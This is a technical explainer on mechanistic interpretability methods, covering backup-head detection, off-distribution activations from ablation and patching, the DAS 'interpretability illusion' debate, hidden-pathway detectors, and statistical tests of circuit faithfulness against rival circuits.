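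The search method applies this subtraction to one candidate at a time. It first ablates the candidate in the intact model and measures how far the output probabilities move. It then ablates the known heads, ablates the candidate as well, and measures the additional movement. The candidate's score is the second measurement minus the first. Scoring all 141 heads other than the name movers takes 283 ablated runs and doesn't require knowing the right answers.

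A toy case shows why measurements on the intact model may not be enough. Let the output be $q + (1 - q)b$, where $q$ is 1 if the primary heads work and 0 if they don't, and $b$ is the backup's activation. When $q = 1$, changing $b$ has no effect, so the backup looks like a component that does nothing, even though the output equals $b$ when $q = 0$.

With zeros as the replacement, the method ranked a documented IOI backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best gradient-based score from the intact model and 76% for the size of each head's effect after the ablation, without the subtraction. The result depended on removing the right heads, since the figure dropped to about 40% when the researchers removed other sets of three heads, matched for the damage they did. Freezing the normalisation raised the original 94% to 98%, so rescaling wasn't producing the signal.

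These labels aren't fully independent of the method, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by ablating the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore built a second reference set of five heads using only attention patterns and other measurements from the intact model. The method again scored 98% on this set.

The list of candidates still needs checking. Only four of the top eight heads were documented backups. The score ignores direction, so a head that becomes more harmful after the ablation ranks as highly as one that becomes more helpful. In tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the score agreed only weakly with the repair measured by freezing each candidate (average rank correlation 0.12). The method also needs a starting set of primary heads. Someone testing a published circuit can use the circuit as that set, then freeze the highest-scoring heads outside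 it one at a time to see which ones maintain the behaviour.

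## Checking for activations the model would not normally produce

In the previous section's example, zero ablation set a neuron to 0, although its values on the two statements were 5 and 3. Researchers call an activation *off-distribution* if the intact model would not produce it on real inputs. Training never shaped how later layers respond to such an activation, so their response may have nothing to do with how the model normally works. That response can damage the behaviour even if the ablated component carried nothing useful, or restore it even if the circuit is wrong.

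### Unnatural values and unnatural combinations

An activation of zeros is often unnatural by itself, and a mean activation can be too. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and its activation on real prompts is (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) or (0, −2), each equally often. The mean is (0, 0), which is 2 units away from every activation the component produces. Suppose also that four neurons in the next layer each respond to a different one of these points (the first computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 1)$, for example). On any real prompt, one of these neurons outputs 1 and the others output 0, but at the mean all four output 0. A later neuron that computes 1 minus their sum therefore outputs 0 on every real prompt and 1 under mean ablation.

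Mean ablation can activate a ReLU neuron that is inactive on every prompt only if there is another layer between the ablated activation and that neuron. If the neuron reads the activation directly, its input is below the threshold on every prompt, so the average input is too. Zero ablation can activate such a neuron without an intermediate layer, because zero may lie outside the range of the natural activations.

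Activations can also be natural one by one but not together. Suppose that two heads always agree, both giving 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and that the score is the sum of their outputs. A later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 - 1)$, which is 0 on both prompts. If the researcher replaces only the second head's output with its corrupted value, the neuron fires. Let it change the score by 3 points, in one direction or the other:

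| Heads replaced | $h_1, h_2$ | Neuron | Score if the neuron opposes the answer | Score if it supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1, −1 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Both | −1, −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

When a neuron that never fires in the intact model opposes the answer, replacing the second head lowers the score by 5 points, 3 of them because of that neuron. Replacing the first head as well recovers 1 point, because the heads agree again. The experiment itself causes this reversal. When the neuron supports the answer, replacing one head seems to improve the model.

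Resampling each component from a different prompt produces many mutually inconsistent activations. Taking every replacement value from one corrupted prompt keeps the ablated components consistent with each other, though not with the circuit. In edge ablation, two later components can also receive different versions of the same head's output, which never happens in an intact run.

Unnatural combinations are almost impossible to avoid. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) consider natural activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside it, $1.41r$ from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates always produces points in the natural set only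 if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A convex set with this property must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The activations of a transformer's heads don't fill such a box, because late heads depend on early ones.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

The best-known dispute about off-distribution activations concerns patches to a single direction within a component. Researchers make such patches because a model may store a feature, such as which name came first, along one direction in a large activation rather than in a whole head or layer. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a unit vector $v$, they change only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

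$$a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v.$$

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds $v$ by gradient descent, looking for the direction whose patch changes the model's answer as intended.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how the search can succeed with a direction that the model doesn't use. This direction is the sum of a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output, and a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but stays constant on real prompts. Patching along either one alone doesn't work, but patching along their sum uses the feature's variation in the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one.

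Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal travels through $h_3$, while $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is always 0. When a run with $x = 1$ is patched from a run with $x = 5$, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for $x = 5$, but the patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged and works by giving $h_2$ a value that no input produces.

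Many directions in an MLP layer's activation space are disconnected. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neuron activations at each position and multiplies them by a matrix with only 768 outputs. Changes within the matrix's *nullspace*, which has at least 2,304 dimensions, therefore have no effect. The remaining dimensions form its *rowspace*. Makelov and colleagues propose splitting a learned direction into its nullspace and rowspace parts and patching along only the rowspace part. If patching still has the effect, the direction is probably genuine.

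They tried this on IOI, in the MLP layer between the last S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The patches were meant to switch the position of the repeated name and so make the model choose the wrong one:

| Patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Rowspace part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
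| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole layer slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction in it removed almost half of the model's preference. Makelov and colleagues explain that the layer can also be described as having two directions whose effects normally cancel, so patching only one of them stops the cancellation.

They expect the problem to be common. They argue that whenever two components communicate a feature through the residual stream, any MLP layer between them probably contains a direction that appears to carry that feature. They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights. This could explain why earlier researchers found they could edit a fact into a model at layers that don't seem to store it.

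### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, accept the geometry and agree that it will be common, but reject the word "illusion". They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who studied variance across prompts. Real inputs make activations vary along some directions and not others, and nothing requires that variation to avoid the nullspace of the next matrix. In their view, a patch that works through such a direction is a discovery about the network.

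They also argue that the rowspace test rejects good explanations. In the toy network, $h_3$ is the obvious genuine direction, but its rowspace part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify $h_3$ as illusory.

This result depends on using the rowspace part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as patching along the direction this part defines, which means rescaling it to unit length. The hidden values then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so $h_3$ passes. According to the reply's footnote, rescaling makes the problem worse, but direct calculation shows the opposite. Even so, the illusory direction also passes, because the toy network is too small for the test to tell the two directions apart. The network has one output, so its rowspace is a single line, and both directions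 have the same rowspace part after rescaling. At the reduced length, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one only 20%.

The criticism of the experiments is stronger. Wu and colleagues treat switching 4.2% of answers as a null result, given that the model gets 91.6% of the task right. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, and three components with an effect of this size would switch the answer. But their evidence from factual recall is weaker, because they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction fitted to one pair may only insert that pair's answer.

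The two groups are partly judging different claims. The patch shows that someone can influence GPT-2's choice of name through this MLP layer, but not that the layer carries the name's position in normal operation. The whole-layer patch is good evidence that it doesn't. Comparing the two patches requires neither a rowspace test nor agreement on what counts as an "illusion", so anyone who reports a direction should also report the effect of patching the whole component. These experiments left it unclear how often DAS finds dormant pathways. The two positions have since become closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), whose abstract blames "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.

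### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues extend the question from DAS to other interventions. They tested adding the difference between two groups' mean activations, replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds it from a few learned features), and a version of DAS. They compared altered and natural activations using the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance that the points in one cloud have to move to match another. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Some published experiments make much larger changes, multiplying a feature's activation by up to 15.

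Grant and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate the methods, because a departure can be harmless. Let $\psi$ be the computation that follows the intervention and $X$ a set of natural activations. A change $d$ lies in the *behavioural null-space* if

$$\psi(x + d) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Such a change doesn't affect claims about what $\psi$ computes as a whole, but it may affect claims about the steps inside $\psi$. A divergence is *pernicious* if it undermines the claim, and they describe two ways this can happen. The divergence can activate a *hidden pathway*, which is inactive on natural inputs, or cause a *dormant behavioural change*, which appears only in contexts the researcher didn't test.

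Their example of a hidden pathway has two classes of input with two activations each:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The network answers "A" if any of three neurons fires. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to either B activation makes the network answer "A", as intended. But when it is added to (0, 0, 1, 0), the only neuron that fires computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, and this neuron does not fire on any of the four natural activations. A researcher who looked only at the answer would conclude that the patch had reproduced what puts an input in class A.

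Grant and colleagues then move the patched activation to the nearest point between the two A activations. The neuron stops firing and the network no longer outputs "A". They take this as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. However, the new point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of class A. The network gives it a score of zero, even though it classifies both of the averaged activations as A. The correction has replaced one unnatural activation with another, which is the problem with means described above.

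Adding a third possible answer, "C", exposes a dormant change. With natural activations, the network answers "C" only if a number supplied by the context is above 1.25. After the patch, the threshold drops to 0.75. Tests that only use numbers below 0.75 would miss the difference.

In another of their examples, a network computes $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$, and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ on real inputs, so the two cancel. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 1), replacing $h_2$ with 3 changes the output from 1 to −1, but replacing $h_1$ with 3 as well returns it to 1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

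Their remedy is to add a term, the *counterfactual latent loss*, to DAS training. It pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the feature values the patch is supposed to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small weights on this term reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training only on a version of this term cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The directions learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes.

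The remedy reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Its target is an average, which can fall where there are no data. The method also requires something to train, so it could in principle be adapted to ablation with an optimal constant, but not with zeros or a plain mean.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

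To tell harmful from harmless divergence, a detector needs test cases with known answers. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, create them by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a late MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and the threshold $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers don't change. But an intervention can push the input past the threshold.

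Liu and Chen run each intervention both with the planted units on and with them off. An intervention that produces the intended answer only with the units on is a *wrong-mechanism success*. They run about 1.4 million interventions in total, on two tasks: subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". In three of the four kinds of pathway, at least one neuron takes an unusual value. In the fourth, the planted signal is spread over 128 existing neurons that each stay within their natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

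The obvious detector is the distance between the altered activation and natural ones. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing. Each range covers the averages for the different models, tasks and pathways:

| Detector | Unusual single neurons | Unusual combinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
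| Mahalanobis distance at the site | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' null-space test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after projecting onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance at the site often does worse than guessing, which means that wrong-mechanism successes tend to be *closer* to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can tip the decision after a small change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. (The null-space test takes the part of an altered activation that sticks out from its natural neighbours, adds it to other natural activations, and checks whether the output changes.)

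The detector they propose, *hidden-pathway contribution* (HPC), looks downstream instead. It records the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. It then repeats the altered run with every neuron limited to its range. If $L$ is the logit difference before this step and $L_{\text{lim}}$ the one after it,

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(L)\,(L - L_{\text{lim}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |L|}.$$

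An HPC of 1 means that activity outside the natural range contributed as much to the decision as all activity does in a typical natural run. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful cases. Distance measures then wrongly flagged 93–100% of harmless null-space changes, the null-space test flagged 4%, and HPC flagged none.

These results favour HPC somewhat because, for one kind of pathway, limiting neurons to their range is almost the same as switching off the planted units, which is how Liu and Chen define the right answer. The combination-only pathways are a more informative test, and no detector is reliable on them. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, limiting the neurons scored 0.39 and the projected version scored 0.48. The results can also change with hardware. Rerunning one GPT-2 setup on another GPU lowered HPC's score from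 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

The experiments bear on the earlier dispute because they show that DAS readily uses a hidden pathway when one exists. On the pronoun task, when the pathways involved unusual single neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual downstream activations during training reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, but DAS also succeeded less often.

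The results were much better in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had an HPC above 1 for any model and task. The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the main directions of variation. When they excluded up to four of these directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this version's successes on subject-verb agreement exceeded that threshold. This partly supports both sides of the dispute, since ordinary patches rarely gave a visible sign of hidden pathways, but DAS may have found some when it couldn't use the main directions. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes involving unusual neurons but at most 2.6% of those involving only unusual combinations, so the low rates in unmodified models don't rule out successes of the second kind.

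These results also provide little evidence about circuit-only runs, because Liu and Chen altered one activation at one position, whereas a circuit-only run replaces most of the model.

### A practical check

A researcher can start by comparing the ablated activations with natural ones. The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of activations from intact runs. It measures distance in units of natural variation, so a small step in a direction that hardly varies counts as large. Suppose that the two agreeing heads from the beginning of this section have a little noise, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. The natural pair (1, 1) has a distance of 1, while the mixed pair (1, −1) has a distance of 10. Checking each head separately would miss this, because both 1 and −1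 are ordinary values for either head.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, builds this check into activation patching. It fits $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for each component on clean runs and flags patched activations with $D > 2$. It classifies a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original score difference, and as pernicious otherwise.

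Neither cut-off is safe to use unchanged. Distances grow with the number of dimensions, and for normally distributed data in $d$ dimensions, a typical natural activation has a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$. In the 4,096-dimensional models that Nadaf studies, that is 64, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every activation. A better threshold is the 99th percentile of $D$ on natural activations held out from the fitting. The effect-size rule is also too crude, because ablating an important component *should* have a large effect, even if the replacement value is unnatural. Nadaf describes the check as only a partial mitigation.

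Mean ablation always passes a Mahalanobis test that uses the same mean, because $D(\mu) = 0$. In the four-point example, the mean is the only unnatural point, yet its Mahalanobis distance is 0 while every natural activation's is 1.41. The mean's distance to the nearest natural activation is 2, so checking that distance does identify it as unnatural.

The full check has four steps:

1. Save activations from intact runs on clean and corrupted prompts, and hold some of them out. If there are fewer prompts than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so reduce the dimensions first. (Liu and Chen use 200.)
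2. At the ablated sites, compare both distances with those of the held-out activations. Include joint distances for components that the same later component reads.
3. Repeat the comparison in the residual stream after later layers, and count the MLP neurons outside their natural range. Some will be outside even in an intact run. With 0.1% cut off at each end, GPT-2 small should have about 74 of its 36,864 neurons out of range at any one position.
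4. Limit those neurons to their range, run the model again, and see whether the faithfulness score changes.

| At the site | Downstream | Score after limiting neurons | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Unchanged | No sign of an artefact, but unusual combinations may remain |
| Unnatural | Natural | Unchanged | Probably harmless for claims about the model's output |
| Either | Unnatural | Unchanged | Later layers behave unusually, but the score doesn't seem to depend on it |
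| Either | Unnatural | Changed | Part of the damage or recovery may be an artefact |

The last result is a reason to repeat the experiment with other replacement values. It doesn't prove an artefact, because limiting neurons is itself an ablation and can trigger self-repair. Passing the check doesn't rule one out either, particularly since HPC covers only MLP neurons at the final position and misses pathways through attention. Even when a circuit's components stay intact, ablating the rest of the model alters their inputs. The next section examines this effect with a restoration experiment.

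### Why some departure is acceptable

Allowing only natural activations would rule out most ablation. If a component always carries certain information on real prompts, removing that information while leaving everything else unchanged creates a state that no real prompt could produce. Replacing the entire state with that of another prompt avoids this problem, but then the run doesn't show what individual components do.

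Sometimes only unnatural combinations of activations can provide the evidence, too. If two heads agree on every prompt, showing which one the later layers use requires an experiment that makes them disagree. In the two-head example, the neuron that detects disagreement would distort the result, but limiting that neuron to its natural value of 0 would leave a score of 0, halfway between 2 and −2, correctly indicating that the heads count equally.

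How much departure from normal activations a researcher can accept depends on the claim. Someone who wants to control a model's output needs an intervention that works reliably across many contexts, and it may not matter whether the model ever produces that output the same way on its own. To claim that a circuit is the model's own mechanism, a researcher should also show that the faithfulness score holds up under several replacement values and does not depend on downstream activity that intact runs never produce. Grant and colleagues think that large and varied test sets are enough for many practical projects, but that anyone giving a complete account of a model's mechanism would have to treat any departure outside the null-space as potentially misleading.

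## Comparing a circuit with rivals and on other prompts

A circuit that scores 87% under several replacement values and passes the off-distribution check may still be a poor explanation. Another circuit of the same size might score 95%, or the 87% might hold only for prompts with one wording. To find out, a researcher has to compare the circuit with other circuits and test it on prompts that weren't used to find it.

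### Random circuits

A random circuit is the easiest rival to beat. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. They build 100 random circuits, adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit has the required number of edges, and count how many are less faithful than the published circuit. The published circuit has to beat 96 of the 100 before they can conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it beats at least 90% of random circuits in general.

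They tested four circuits from trained models: IOI, Greater-Than, the Python documentation circuit ("docstring") and an induction circuit, which continues repeated text (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it predicts "ley"). The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits, which come from much smaller models, were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

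Beating random circuits shows that a circuit is better than chance, but not that it is the best of its size, because a random circuit almost always lacks something essential. If a behaviour needs 50 particular edges, a random 90% of the model's edges will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50}$). Random paths don't sample edges uniformly, so the real figure will differ.

Shi and colleagues made the same comparison for runs with the circuit removed. For all four circuits, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of equally many edges from outside it. When the random sets could include the circuit's own edges, ablating the docstring circuit no longer clearly did more damage than ablating a random set.

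Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random sets until they covered the whole model. On IOI and Greater-Than, ablating everything moved the model's performance less than ablating the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. A likely reason is that a fully ablated model answers as it would on the corrupted prompt, whereas a model with only its circuit ablated has to combine signals from two different prompts. The measure is a squared distance, so it doesn't show whether the circuit-removed run fell below the empty circuit or rose far above the full model. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

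Three stricter tests compare the circuit with an ideal one. *Equivalence* requires the circuit to outperform the full model on about half of the prompts (40–60%, given the tolerance used). *Independence* requires the model's performance with the circuit removed to be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. *Minimality* requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than edges from random paths added to the circuit. The known circuits of two compiled models passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none.

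The equivalence test does not account for the size of the differences between the circuit and the model. A circuit that scores 0.01 above the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 points above it on half the prompts and 3 points below it on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss real violations.

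The minimality failures are easier to interpret. About half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without affecting faithfulness. As the researchers removed more edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness moved up and down instead of falling steadily, which they link to components such as the negative name movers.

### Rival circuits of equal size

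A harder test is to compare the circuit with one that someone might have published instead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* asks whether faithfulness can be used to identify the better of two circuits of the same size.

The researchers started from reference circuits for 14 tasks. Four are published circuits in trained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, docstring, and a set of eight GPT-2 heads that complete acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small models built to contain known circuits. For each task, the researchers created up to 180 rival circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the reference circuit with components outside it.

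They scored every circuit in two ways. Its faithfulness was the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. They measured this under resampling, means and zeros. Its *held-out agreement* was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit-only run gave the same answer as the full model, always under resampling. (For Greater-Than, any valid later year counted.) A *misranking* is a pair in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness has the lower agreement. These are the misranking rates when rivals compete with each other:

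| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| InterpBench, lowest to highest | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

On Greater-Than under zero ablation, the preferred circuit was the better one less than half the time. It agreed with the model on fewer prompts, by an average of 25.5 percentage points, compared with only 1.2 points under resampling.

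InterpBench is the clearest example because the true circuit is known. In one of its models, 129 of 180 rivals scored above the true circuit under zero ablation, although their agreement was on average 61 points lower than the true circuit's. In the same model, mean ablation misranked no rivals in this way, and resample ablation misranked two.

Changing the output metric can make misranking more common. On IOI under zero ablation, KL divergence misranked 19.5% of pairs, while logit difference misranked 79% and probability difference 74%. Here, the latter two metrics measure the circuit's own margin between right and wrong answers rather than its closeness to the full model, so a circuit whose margin overshoots the model's gets a better score.

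All three metrics favoured the worse circuit in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons on the four language-model tasks, and in 2,378 of those 5,809 the loss was at least five points. The three scores come from the same ablated runs, so one artefact can distort all of them. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments.

Hand-made rivals may be unrealistic, so the researchers also compared circuits found by four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges. They ran each method 30 times per task with different random seeds and extracted circuits the same size as the reference circuit. On the four language-model tasks, the misranking rates under resample ablation were 13.2% for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG rate rose to 46.2%.

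The rates under resampling are higher than for the hand-made rivals, but the losses were much smaller. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, which on most tasks is two answers out of 300, since each circuit answered the 100 test prompts three times with different replacement activations. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings involved a loss of five points or more. The researchers set no minimum gap for these counts, so the 13–24% includes many pairs of circuits that are equally good or nearly so. Small random differences will put equally good circuits in the wrong order about half the time. Zero ablation led to more serious errors, with a loss of at least five points in 506 of 2,192 misrankings.

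### Context distortion

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes misranking to *context distortion*. A circuit-only run leaves the circuit's components intact but changes their inputs, so they no longer compute what they do in the intact model. A circuit can score well because the replacement values disrupt it less, even if it reproduces the model less well than a rival does.

In a toy version, a head computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + c - 1)$, where $x$ is 0 or 1 and carries the answer, and $c$ is a constant 1 from a component outside the circuit. Normally the head outputs $x$. Zero ablation sets $c$ to 0, so the head outputs 0 on every prompt. A rival circuit uses a cruder cue that is right 80% of the time. It doesn't need $c$, so it now looks better. Mean ablation and resampling would both supply $c = 1$ and rank the circuits correctly. If $c$ varied with the prompt, however, resampling could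 also supply the wrong value.

To test this explanation, the researchers picked 100 pairs from the search outputs that faithfulness misranked on both the validation and the test prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. Half were misrankings under resampling, and the rest were split evenly between means and zeros. For each pair, they did the following:

1. Save the activations from an intact run on each prompt.
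2. Choose some of the components that receive ablated inputs, and give them the saved activations in place of the replacement values. Do this for both circuits, and leave the circuits themselves unchanged.
3. Score both circuits again on the validation prompts. If the better circuit now wins, try the same restoration on the test prompts.

They tried ten random choices at each of five levels, from 80% of the receiving components down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one restoration put the pair in the right order on both sets of prompts. The 5% level was enough in 60 cases, where the typical successful restoration affected a single component and 17 of its incoming connections.

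### How strong is the evidence?

The 96% is hard to interpret because each case allowed up to 50 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of reversing the order for reasons unrelated to context distortion, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 92% of the time. Checking the result on test prompts rules out restorations that only work on the validation prompts, but not those that reliably reverse a ranking for reasons other than context distortion.

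Restoring more of the intact activations brings both circuits closer to the full model and narrows the gap between their scores. A small change can then reverse their ranking, and the researchers counted any reversal larger than about one part in a million.

The researchers partly answer this objection in an appendix. If only the first successful attempt at each level goes on to the test prompts, the total drops from 96 to 95. But they also report that they ran no matched random controls. All 100 pairs began in the wrong order, so the experiment can't show how often the same search would turn a *correct* ranking into a wrong one. If it did so for 90 of 100 correctly ranked pairs, the 96 successes would be very weak evidence. The 60 successes at the smallest level are better evidence, although the search might reverse as many correct rankings at that level.

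The restored activations may also contain the answer. The researchers acknowledge this and treat restoration as a diagnostic rather than a better way to score circuits.

A more basic problem is that held-out agreement is also measured on an ablated run. The Greater-Than results show that zero ablation and resampling rank the same circuits very differently, but this counts against zero ablation only if resampling is right. There is good reason to trust resampling for InterpBench, because the true circuits reach 97–100% agreement under it and agreement generally falls as more of their components are swapped. There is much less reason to trust it for docstring, where the published circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of prompts. Either that circuit is poor or resampling understates its quality, and if resampling understates it, agreement is a bad standard for judging its rivals.

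When faithfulness also uses resampling, both scores come from the same kind of ablation, so misrankings must arise from the different prompts or from the difference between KL divergence and answer agreement. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of 0.001 but the wrong answer. One that gives them 99% and 1% has the right answer but a KL divergence of 1.57. This counts as a misranking, but the ranking by KL divergence is the better one because the first circuit is plainly the closer match to the model.

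To separate these causes, one could use a simple baseline, ranking the circuits by answer agreement on the validation prompts and counting how often that ranking fails on the test prompts. The metric and the ablation would be the same for both sets, so any remaining misranking would be due to sampling.

Even with these objections, the large losses on InterpBench under zero ablation are a good reason not to select circuits by zero-ablation scores. The argument that context distortion explains the small misrankings under resampling is much weaker.

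### When several circuits pass

Several different circuits can tie for the best score. In six of the ten InterpBench models, 30 runs of EAP-IG produced 30 different circuits of the same size as the true one, and their average agreement with the model was 100.00%. These circuits may differ in only a few edges, but agreement on the test prompts doesn't distinguish them. Among InterpBench search outputs in general, 38% of comparisons were ties on agreement.

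Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* if different values of it would produce the same data. Circuits can be non-identifiable even when the data include ablations. In the earlier example, where any two of the heads P, Q and R are enough, the circuits {P, Q}, {P, R} and {Q, R} are all perfectly sufficient and necessary. Testing more prompts won't distinguish them, because the heads are interchangeable. Ablating every subset would show that all three heads contribute. The right description is "any two of these three", which a list of two heads can't express.

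This also happens outside toy models. Rai and colleagues cite work by Xi Chen and others (2026) showing that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in a language model.

Some of the variety comes from the search method rather than the model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that EAP-IG returns noticeably different circuits when it runs on a fresh sample of the same kind of prompts. Wu and colleagues trace part of this to how EAP-IG scores an edge. It gradually changes the corrupted input into the clean one, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the total change in the edge's activation $a$:

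$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_k \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right).$$

Here $M$ is the output metric and $K$ is the number of steps. Their alternative, CEAP, weights the gradient at each step by how much the activation changes during that step.

The difference can change how two edges rank. Suppose one edge contributes $a^2$ to the output, and $a$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays there. CEAP's estimate approaches the true contribution, 1, as the steps become small. EAP-IG gives 1.5, because it also counts the high gradient in the second half, when $a$ no longer changes. Both methods give 1.2 for a second edge with a linear contribution of 1.2, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks the second edge below the first. Wu and colleagues prove that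 CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their contributions are separate and additive, as they are here. In their experiments, circuits found from different samples overlapped at least as much under CEAP as under EAP-IG, and often more.

### Worst-case prompts

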